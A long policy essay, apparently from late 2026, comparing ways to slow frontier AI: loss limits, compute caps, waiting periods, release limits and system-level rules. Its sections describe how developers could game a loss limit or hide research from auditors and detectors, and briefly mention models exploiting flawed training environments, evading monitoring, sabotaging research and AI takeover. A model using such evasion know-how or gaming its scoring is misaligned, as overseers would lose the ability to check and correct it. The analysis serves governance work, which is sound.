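Kaplan's stated concern is recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which he says developers must avoid while they remain uncertain about alignment. He values loss as a measurement but finds three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. To show this he sets the loss of several models beside their scores on the AECI, an internal Anthropic index that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, as the ECI does. oaoage gives the values for four OpenAI models:

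| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the rule would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

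Pretraining loss also does not capture the effect of longer reasoning, which Pachocki acknowledges in his post does not reduce the loss. Scaffolds and the number of copies do not affect it either. The booking company's 500 systems have the same pretraining loss as the single model that fixed one fault in five. A limit on loss would therefore let deployment grow as much as customers liked, along with whatever capability comes with deployment.

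Pachocki concedes that loss does not account for advances outside pretraining, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". How much this gap matters depends on how far post-training can go without a better pretrained model. Raschka's description suggests a constraint, since he sees pretraining as supplying a model's knowledge and later training as giving it access to that knowledge. Larsen and colleagues consider the question open but think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. That AI could then build smarter systems despite the cap. In that case, a loss limit would not prevent the self-improvement that Kaplan most wants to avoid.

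### Making the number worse on purpose

A loss limit would give developers a reason to make their test results look worse, though they usually want them to look good. Kaplan thinks they would give up almost nothing by doing so. According to the Chinese report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), he argues that a developer could adjust its training to worsen the loss without weakening the model.

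Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately crude example in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives the letter a probability of zero, and since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one Z in the test text makes the whole loss infinite.

Another version would be harder to spot. A developer could train a model with a loss of 0.76 to give a probability of one in ten billion to some harmless token that makes up 1% of the test text. Each occurrence of that token would then add 23 to the total loss instead of something near 0.76, which would raise the average by about 0.22, to 0.98. A model that can solve open problems in mathematics would then have almost the same score as GPT-3.5.

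Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training algorithms and datasets to look for such tricks. The auditors might also briefly train the model further to recover abilities the developer had deliberately hidden. In the example above, a little training on ordinary text would probably bring the missing token back. But some cases would be unclear even to a competent auditor. A company might have sound technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text, and either could worsen the model's next-token loss. The company might also use training data that worsens the loss in ways that extra training cannot easily undo.

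They still think loss is harder to game than a requirement that each company write a convincing safety case, because a rule based on loss at least involves a concrete number. They expect others to notice the worst abuses and amend the standard. That expectation seems reasonable for companies that joined voluntarily and want the arrangement to last, but less so for a company that believes the next model will decide its future.

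### Where the effort would go instead

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. If a training environment (a task and its scoring) contains a mistake, the model may learn to score well by exploiting it. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies that could no longer improve their pretrained models would presumably build more environments, and do so faster.

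Pretraining research would continue as well. Lorica infers from Kaplan's article that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and Larsen and colleagues treat the resulting stock of unused methods as a serious problem. Someone might steal or leak the methods, which would help developers outside the agreement. Capability could also jump once the limit loosened or a company broke it; felipecalerof gave the same warning about a complete halt. If gw is right, such a jump has a precedent at OpenAI, where two years of stored research came out in a few months.

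Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. In the simple version they examine, nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would still slow AI down, and that a later spurt would do net harm only if the danger from faster progress outweighed the benefit of the time gained. The stock of unused advances would also be somewhat smaller than under a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep using their advances in post-training. They would prefer to restrict pretraining research as well as training runs, and they rank the plain loss limit below other pacing proposals.

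Kaplan would keep loss as a measurement, but he also wants developers to track the overall capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A score for overall capability would have put o3 above GPT-4.5, although any such score has the weaknesses of the tests it is based on. The measure of evasion is close to OpenAI's proposed first condition, so the two companies agree more about when development may go further than about how to define the limit.

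The speed of AI research is a property of a company rather than of a model, so it could rise while every model's loss and test scores stayed the same, for instance if engineers gave more experiments to more copies of an existing model. Tracking it would require records of how a developer uses AI internally, which no test of a model can supply. Kaplan thinks his measures would work together with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period after each new model. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones.

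## The case for expanding use while restricting AI research and release

Leicht argues in *homeostatic ai progress* that deployment and development trade off directly as long as compute is scarce, since a company cannot use the same compute to serve customers and to build its next model. Larsen and Dean want to use this trade-off to slow AI down by capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. This cap limits a proportion, whereas Felipecalerof's taxed research budget limits an amount. The cap does not limit any single training run or any model's ability.

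The think tank IFP proposes a conditional version of this approach. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to other work, such as inference and new applications.

### Moving compute from research to customers

Larsen and Dean illustrate their cap with a company that uses most of its compute for research and then shifts much of it to serving customers.

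| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean's capabilities total, which includes customer use that feeds back into training, falls from 66% to 20%, while compute for customers grows 2.7 times. If every customer's use grew in proportion, the booking company could run about 1,340 copies of its repair system instead of 500, with the model unchanged.

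To produce such figures, a company would log every job on its chips in a database. Each entry would give the chip type, the time and the number of GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). For research, the entry would also name the person responsible, link to the code and datasets, and list any AI agents or further jobs it started. For customer use, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. The company would also keep the transcript, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention contract, which bars the company from storing conversations. Because chips differ in speed, the company would convert GPU-hours to a common unit before adding them up.

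AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean count any work that increases capability as capabilities research, even if it also makes models safer. That includes experimenting with algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and running inference to support any of these. They concede that capabilities research is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

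An earlier plan from the same organisation, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), tries to avoid the distinction. It suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. A company that did capabilities research in the published part would pay for all of the compute and share the discovery with its competitors. However, safety researchers might avoid using the company's real production code for fear of leaking it, which would make their work less useful. The plan would therefore start with a low requirement, such as 5%, and raise it if the arrangement seemed to work.

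### How much time a cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AIs doing AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up something more durable.

The delay is modest for such a deep cut because research does not slow in proportion to its compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of a single AI company, assumes that

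research speed ∝ √(research share × total compute)

at a given level of AI capability. Halving the research share therefore reduces the speed to 1/√2, or 71%, of what it was. In Gan's baseline, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. With half the research share it takes 22.1 months, a delay of about four. Without growth in total compute the delay would be 7.5 months, but in his baseline the company's compute doubles every six months, so the slowed company reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had on the original schedule.

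Under the same formula, Larsen and Dean's cap would stretch the 18 months to about 27 for a company that starts at 64% and drops to 15%. This nine-month delay is reasonably close to their estimate of a year, given that the two calculations use different starting points and different models of AI progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an exponent of 0.45 for compute instead of a square root, and 0.55 for research labour, human or AI. With labour unchanged, a cut from 64% to 19% would reduce research to 58% of its former speed, compared with 54% under Gan's formula. The exponents are modelling choices, however, and a company whose research depended less on compute would lose less time.

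In Gan's equations, slower research also increases what he calls state risk, because each dangerous AI model remains in use for longer before a safer or stronger one replaces it. This risk depends on how capable the models are and how many months pass, but not on how much people use them. Serving 2.7 times as many requests therefore adds no danger in his equations, so they leave out one of the main worries about expanding use.

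Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In his baseline, it should come from customers if they could later use the compute that research no longer needs once AI reaches the top level, because cutting research would delay that gain. If research takes more than about 64% of compute, the extra compute should come from research instead. According to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that was not capabilities research, but Gan thinks the accounts favour taking the compute from research.

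AI Futures Project raised a more basic objection to a constant percentage in August. It would gain most of its time while models are still relatively weak, but a slowdown is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the available AI can help with safety research. The plan's preferred regime was a limit on each company's estimated risk, for example 1% a month, which would hold a company back more as its models became more dangerous. By December the group considered research caps the better choice for now. The August text already gave some reasons for caution about risk limits, which depend on competent assessors whom companies would press to find their models safe.

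### Checking the figures

A company could use a false disclosure to hide the very research that the cap is meant to slow. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to check both that the company uses its visible compute as it says and that it has no other compute. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their figures about every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and that a third party verify them. They do not think this basic procedure could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error near 6% even under considerable pressure.

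If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15% cap could actually be using 21%. By Gan's square-root rule, its research would then be about 18% faster than the cap allows. That would weaken the slowdown but not cancel it, so the cap could still work with an error of this size, though probably not with one of 20 or 30 points.

As one check, each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities research, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute classified this way was really going to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If a fiftieth was, the chance would be 55%, but there would also be little hidden research. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises capabilities research from its description, which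 is hard when the same experiment can improve both safety and performance.

Sampling the database cannot reveal work that is missing from it. Larsen and Dean especially worry about research on computers outside the company's accounts and capabilities work labelled as something else. They note that either can happen without explicit lies, because staff under pressure to meet a target tend to classify doubtful cases in the company's favour. They want the company to state explicitly that it does neither. This statement would first appear in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and move as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties.

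Physical measurements could eventually provide a check that doesn't depend on the company's records. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current supplied to a GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or running a model. A detector fitted only to idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he alternated training with declared inference, the detector found all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator was secretly training during the recording used to fit the detector, the detector could miss hidden training and give no sign that anything was wrong.

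Telling training from inference would also not fully separate research from customer use. Coding agents that help design the next model do inference, and so does a model attempting practice tasks during reinforcement learning. The current they draw might look much like that of customer requests. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for proving that a particular model produced a particular response, which might help an inspector check that a company was not using a forbidden model. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey for non-specialists, concludes that the technical tools are not yet ready to deploy. For now, a cap would depend mostly on records, people with access to the company, and employees willing to report cheating.

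### Whether wider use makes models stronger

The most obvious way for use to increase capability is through revenue. A company that sells more inference can buy more chips, so its research compute can grow even if research's share of the total is fixed. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's baseline, a company that had cut research from 64% to 19% of its compute would regain its original research compute in about ten and a half months. Anthropic's compute spending did grow at about that rate from mid-2025 to mid-2026, although Gan regards this as a fast case. A company that had stayed at 64% would by then have 3.4 times as much research compute, so the cap would still slow research, but it would not hold capability at a particular level. To do that, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total amount of research compute, and the company would lose part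 of what it gained by serving more customers.

Conversations with users can also become training data. Larsen and Dean therefore count the compute behind such conversations as capabilities compute, as with the 2% in their example. But GPU-hours don't measure how much the developer learns from a conversation. A few thousand transcripts that show exactly where a model fails might teach the developer more than millions of routine ones. The August plan is stricter, since companies would agree not to train on customer data at all.

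That plan would also ban companies from buying AI-generated data. Otherwise an outside firm could become a customer, use the model to generate training material, grade it, and sell the best of it back to the developer. This would look like ordinary customer use in the developer's logs, even though the firm's work would help train the next model. Zero-data-retention contracts make this harder to detect because there is no transcript to read.

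The machines and software that serve customers are also useful in research. Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of inference, so a method that reduces the compute needed for customer requests could also reduce the compute needed for training. AI Futures Project acknowledges that people would continue to improve inference efficiency even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies might also generate large amounts of training data before a limit took effect and use it afterwards. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its compute in a company filing as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that it could return much of its customer capacity to research when a cap ended. Anthropic also warns in the filing that some of its infrastructure might be poorly suited to new needs, so the switch might not be complete.

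Rules can limit how much usage data returns to developers, at least at honest companies. Revenue growth is much harder to separate from the plan, because customers' money makes it tolerable for companies to do less research. Wider use may also improve safety, since developers learn from watching models in the world, and Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Despite the feedback from wider use, reallocation can therefore still slow the growth of capability, but a ceiling would require stopping it.

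### Making new models wait

A research cap limits compute, but better AI can make the remaining compute more productive. By Tadepalli's formula, a company that cut its research share from 64% to 19% would regain its former speed if AI made its researchers 2.7 times as productive. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after accounting for growth in research compute. He thinks this favours restricting compute, but both AI help and compute growth could be limited.

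A waiting period limits the AI labour available for AI research. The August plan from AI Futures Project would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do or assist this research. If a developer finished a stronger model every 90 days and gave it to customers at once, a nine-month wait would leave its researchers with a model about three generations older than the one its customers had. A 60-day wait would let the researchers use the newest model for the last 30 days before its successor arrived, and a 14-day wait would let them use it for 76 of the 90 days.

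The wait matters most when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. If models improve slowly, the wait hinders researchers little, so AI Futures Project expects that people who doubt rapid self-improvement may find the rule easier to accept. The rule would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. By then, the public would already have experience with the model.

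In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. It outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

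Anthropic has so far adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would add only 84 days even if six more generations remained before people lost control. He also criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer period unless competitors do the same.

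Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project is more favourable, although his estimates are smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median delays from the group's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
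| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These figures are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The four-week estimate for the 14-day wait is well below Häggström's 84 days, partly because he generously assumed that all progress would stop during each wait. In practice, researchers can keep working with the previous model.

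Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different effects of the delay. Anthropic may lose a good part of its commercial lead in six weeks, but its researchers can continue to develop methods in the meantime and use them when training begins.

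A waiting period needs much the same auditing as a compute cap. Lifland points out in a piece on disclosures that inspectors would have to ensure that no internal job was running a restricted model, and that the company wasn't getting research from a customer's copy or using a competitor's model. They would also have to decide which tasks count as AI research. The August plan gives customers the new model immediately, which makes it easier for a company to get around the wait through a customer's copy or a competitor's model.

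elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has greater effects in the long term. They also discuss a freeze, which would permanently bar models above a chosen capability level from AI research. A freeze comes closer to a capability ceiling than the other measures in this view, but it applies only to the AI doing the research. The models that come out of that research could still grow stronger.

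### What a release limit leaves inside the company

Governments and companies have already restricted the release of strong models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats these events as signs that a licensing system exists in practice.

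The restrictions temporarily limited what customers could use, but the models still existed. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on AI Futures Project's notes blog, says that the controls on Claude Fable may also have delayed its use inside Anthropic, but did not delay development. Anthropic had voluntarily gone further with the first version of Claude Mythos, which it began using internally on 24 February and had still not released to the public four months later. During those months, a ceiling measured on public models would have been below the capability of the model Anthropic's own staff were using.

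The internal-public gap is the difference between the strongest model inside a company and the strongest one available to the public. A release limit widens this gap if internal work continues. A waiting period before the company's researchers may use a new model, combined with immediate public release, can reverse it, so that customers have a stronger model than the researchers are allowed to use.

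*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI it releases can be dangerous. A model that automates AI research helps determine the goals of its successor, so the decisive mistake may happen before the public sees anything. A wide gap also gives outsiders less time to understand what AI can do and leaves a small group in control of the strongest systems. The post therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

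Delaying release makes sense in some cases. Someone could use a powerful public model to carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, and a delay gives defenders time to prepare. The post accepts that holding back the first models with such abilities would probably reduce the risk in the short term. Release can also speed up AI research at other companies, which can use the model in their work or train their own models on its answers. The post considers this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release. A release limit may therefore slow a developer's competitors even if it doesn't slow the developer. For the same reason, a waiting period that bound only a model's developer would leave rivals free to use the model for their research as soon as it was released.

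In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected that companies would use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Mythos followed that pattern. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that American and European rules in 2025 focused mainly on systems for outside users and were sometimes unclear about whether they covered internal ones. Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial release. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which affects the company's own research in a way that a pause in sales does not.

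## The case that limits on models will not hold by themselves

Research caps and release limits apply to AI developers, so a customer can still build a better scaffold around a model it can already use. Rules aimed at models assume that training compute and data largely determine what a model can do. Drawing on improvements such as better scaffolds, Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, argued in June 2026 that this assumption becomes less accurate as more capability comes from elsewhere. They expect model-level rules to remain important in the coming years, but want other rules alongside them.

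In this argument, model-level rules are measures that depend on what the model itself can do, such as testing it for dangerous abilities before release, guarding its parameters or training it to refuse harmful requests. A ceiling on loss or test scores is also a model-level rule, and a limit on training compute relies on the same assumption. Export controls on chips and legal protection for whistleblowers are not model-level rules.

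### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues count standard post-training as part of making the model, so the jump from GPT-4o to o3, which came largely from reinforcement learning, is mostly a model gain under their definition. Some of that gain is harder to classify, because reinforcement learning also taught models to use longer reasoning well, and longer reasoning had helped earlier models little.

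They divide non-model gains into three kinds. One is inference gain, which comes from spending more computation when the model runs. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when researchers had it generate many solutions and repeatedly combine them into better ones. If people can get what they want by running an open-weight model for longer, they don't need to trick a proprietary model into helping them.

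Tools, scaffolds, teams of agents and fine-tuning for a narrow use can make a system more capable than the model it is built on. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Several outside teams have also built systems that find such flaws. Most products built on language models add nothing important to what the models can do, but a scaffold that does add something important can spread freely once people know how to build it.

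Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers never had, such as a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues find the size of this gain hard to judge, though they cite research in which specialised data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. Far fewer organisations can exceed a ceiling this way than with a scaffold, because few hold such assets. A developer also cannot test for the gain unless the asset's owner gives it access.

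Continual learning could also weaken model-level rules later. A model that learns continually goes on acquiring knowledge after release, usually by changing its parameters. Most current models stay fixed, partly because training on new tasks tends to damage old abilities. If researchers solve that problem, a model that passed its tests could later become unsafe because a user fed it poisoned data or because it accidentally lost some of its safety training. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 policy paper, predicts that continual learning will make the idea of "the model" as a single object outdated. A regulator would then have to keep measuring the model for as long as people used it.

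The other change is diffusion, the combined effect of many AI systems working and interacting across society. Goemans and colleagues expect these effects to grow as deployment does. This is a problem for a policy meant to hold capability down while use expands, because the policy encourages effects that no test of a single model can assess.

### How a model limit can fail

Goemans and colleagues identify three ways model-level rules can lose their effect. In an elicitation failure, the developer does not discover what people will be able to do with the model. In a mitigation failure, the developer knows about a dangerous ability but cannot prevent its use. The third, which they call overhang cost, is that missing an ability becomes more harmful, even if developers miss abilities no more often than before.

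Suppose testers overlook a dangerous ability in one model out of 20, and each oversight leads to 10 units of damage on average. The expected damage is 0.5 units per model. If people later connect models to more powerful tools and the average damage rises to 40 units, the expected damage rises to 2 units per model. To bring it back to 0.5, testers could overlook a dangerous ability in only one model out of 80.

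The paper focuses on elicitation, where its evidence is strongest. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a cyber-espionage campaign and did not have to train its own model.

Developers can reduce elicitation failures by watching public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques and retesting released models. They can also try to forecast the gains. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting most promising for inference, where researchers have found regular relationships between computation and performance. Gains from scaffolds are less predictable, and for restricted assets and diffusion even the current level is difficult to establish. A regulator could therefore set a reasonably well-founded safety margin for longer reasoning, but much of the margin for everything else would be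 guesswork.

### Laws and moratoriums built around training

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already made a related argument about existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, set its threshold at 10^26. Both thresholds, like American export controls on chips, rested on the belief that progress requires ever larger training runs. As long as that was true, governments could see who was building the strongest models by tracking chips, and could confine the rules to a few rich companies.

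Caputo thought a shortage of good training text might be ending this period. He used the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. If progress in pretraining stopped there, smaller companies would catch up, training chips would become cheaper, and everyone would compete on other techniques. Regulators would have many more companies to watch and less idea where the next advance would come from.

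A legal ceiling could have much the same effect. If the leading companies had to stop at a fixed level, the others would gradually catch up, and all of them would have a reason to look for improvements the law did not cover.

Caputo allowed that the existing rules might keep working if AI progress stalled altogether, or if researchers overcame the data shortage and pretraining remained the main source of progress. The second possibility is closer to what happened in 2026. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster than before, and Raschka took OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued. Better data and algorithms can also reduce the loss, so the revival of pretraining supports a limit on the pretrained model more than a limit on FLOP.

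Caputo also noticed that the AI Act's rules for the most advanced AI are worded to cover "models", while systems and agents built from models may become important sources of risk. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* similarly points out that thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed those models, although they were plainly among the most advanced.

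Moratoriums raise the same difficulty. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The *AI moratorium* page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists news of the bill and a post from February that argues moratoriums freeze only half of the "stack" of layers that make an AI system capable.

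The post is about moratoriums on data centres, which would slow pretraining, post-training and large-scale inference because all three need data centres. A moratorium would do much less to limit scaffolds, the instructions and information that people give a model, or websites and databases redesigned for AI agents. A scaffold can be a few hundred lines of code, and a file of instructions is only text, so an inspector has nothing large to look for. A ban only on training would restrict even less, because companies could keep adding computers for inference.

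The post concedes that developing scaffolds also takes inference, which a shortage of data centres would make more expensive, and that the improvements may soon flatten. It still supports moratoriums and predicts that they would make runaway self-improvement much less likely. But it argues that AI could keep becoming more useful, and more disruptive to employment, even if a moratorium worked exactly as intended.

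### Other places to regulate

Rules for systems would apply to whoever turns a model into something considerably more capable, such as the maker of a coding agent. That company would test the finished product and add safeguards, as model developers do now. Such rules could cover the scaffold in the booking example, which no limit on the model can cover. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a way to decide how strict the rules should be. The method considers a system's parts and design together with the things it can do, such as running code or changing an agent's permissions, and reserves the tightest controls for the most capable systems. Goemans and colleagues say the hard part is finding the few important systems among very many ordinary ones.

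Rules for organisations would place duties on a company as a whole. For instance, a company might have to carry out a new safety review before offering an existing model with much longer reasoning. A limit that takes effect only when a new model appears would not cover that change. Rules for organisations do little to control open-weight models once many unconnected people are using them. They can also turn into box-ticking, and strict licensing may protect established companies from competitors.

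Agent rules would govern what people may delegate to AI agents and how the agents interact. Each agent could have an identity that others can check, limits on what it may access, and a standard way of communicating. These measures could help people trace and stop collusion or a chain of errors among agents that had each passed tests individually.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many models run, so they could notice what a model's developer cannot, such as a customer using an open-weight model for an enormous amount of inference. They could check customers' identities, scan for signs of misuse or look for unusual patterns of computation. Caputo suggests that providers report unauthorised uses in which inference exceeds the model's training compute by a set amount. This would catch only very large operations, since sixteen H100 chips, at the rate given earlier, would need about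 20 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Caputo acknowledges that dangerous uses may not need extraordinary amounts of compute.

Goemans and colleagues also doubt whether harmful inference would stand out from legitimate work. They think the signals would be more useful in combination. For example, a sudden rise in computation, together with a warning from software that detects dangerous content, might justify inspecting selected records. Privacy law and customers' contracts could prevent even that, and someone who owns the necessary chips does not need a cloud provider.

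Society can also prepare for abilities that get past all these controls. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA from suppliers with robust screening. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order keeps the customer from getting the DNA, whether the customer had help from a new model, an old one with a better scaffold, or no AI at all.

Most of these measures would reduce the harm that capable systems do without keeping their capability below a set level. Rules for systems could forbid a product that scored above a ceiling, and a cap on rented inference could limit what some users can do. Agent identities and DNA screening would make a failure of the ceiling less dangerous.

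### Why the base model may still be the main constraint

Goemans and colleagues take seriously the objection that a scaffold or longer reasoning can achieve only what the underlying model makes possible. Big Sleep and other celebrated systems used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues also expect complex systems to gain more from better models. If so, a limit on models would hold back the systems too. Pachocki goes further and treats most other methods as ways of using the intelligence that pretraining supplies.

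The booking example partly supports this objection. Ten attempts gave an 89% chance of a repair. With a weaker model that had only a 1% chance on each attempt, the same scaffold would succeed less than 10% of the time in ten attempts. But the company could still reach 89% by allowing about 222 attempts, so the limit on the model would raise the cost about 22 times without preventing the repair. More attempts would not help if the model had no chance of making the repair.

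Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the best models keep their lead, improvements outside the model let everyone else do more, so more people become able to cause serious harm. This is a good reason to add other rules, but a weaker objection to a ceiling meant to stop the most capable systems from advancing further, since a limit on the base model might still largely achieve that.

The record since 2023 is inconclusive. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. This is strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against a limit on the finished model.

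Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration that came with reasoning models did not appear in every measure of progress. An index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Recent gains might therefore depend on less restrictive conditions, though Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted ones. Longer inference, more reinforcement learning and reasoning models arrived together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

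Under a ceiling on models, all further growth would have to come from outside the model, and the ceiling's value would depend on how soon that growth ran out. Knowing exactly how much past progress came from models would not settle that question.

Researchers could test this with open-weight models, whose parameters stay the same while people invent new ways to use them. They could take a two-year-old model and retest it every six months with the best scaffold then available and a large inference budget. If its results soon levelled off well below those of newer models, that would support the view that the base model is the main constraint. If they kept rising at a rate similar to the improvement between model generations, a limit on models would lose much of its effect within a few years.

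Researchers could also test an old and a new model with the same series of increasingly elaborate scaffolds. If the gap between their scores widened, that would suggest that scaffolds help better models more, and that limiting models would also limit much of what scaffolds can add. If the gap narrowed on tasks hard enough that the new model was not already close to a perfect score, that would suggest that scaffolds can substitute for a better model.

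## How far cheaper training and longer reasoning weaken a compute limit

A developer can get around the purpose of a compute limit without building a scaffold, simply by waiting for better algorithms and data. Researchers express the gain as effective compute:

effective compute = FLOP used in training × accumulated efficiency gain

Suppose a government fixes the limit on training runs at 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, and training efficiency triples every year. After one year, the largest legal run could achieve what would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the original efficiency, about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. That equivalent rises to 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three. Inspectors who counted only operations would not detect the increase.

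### How fast training gets cheaper

One way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through those models. This method requires few assumptions, but each line may rest on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that this pair alone implies an implausible yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

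The other way is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this with the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, treating capability as a sum of two terms:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

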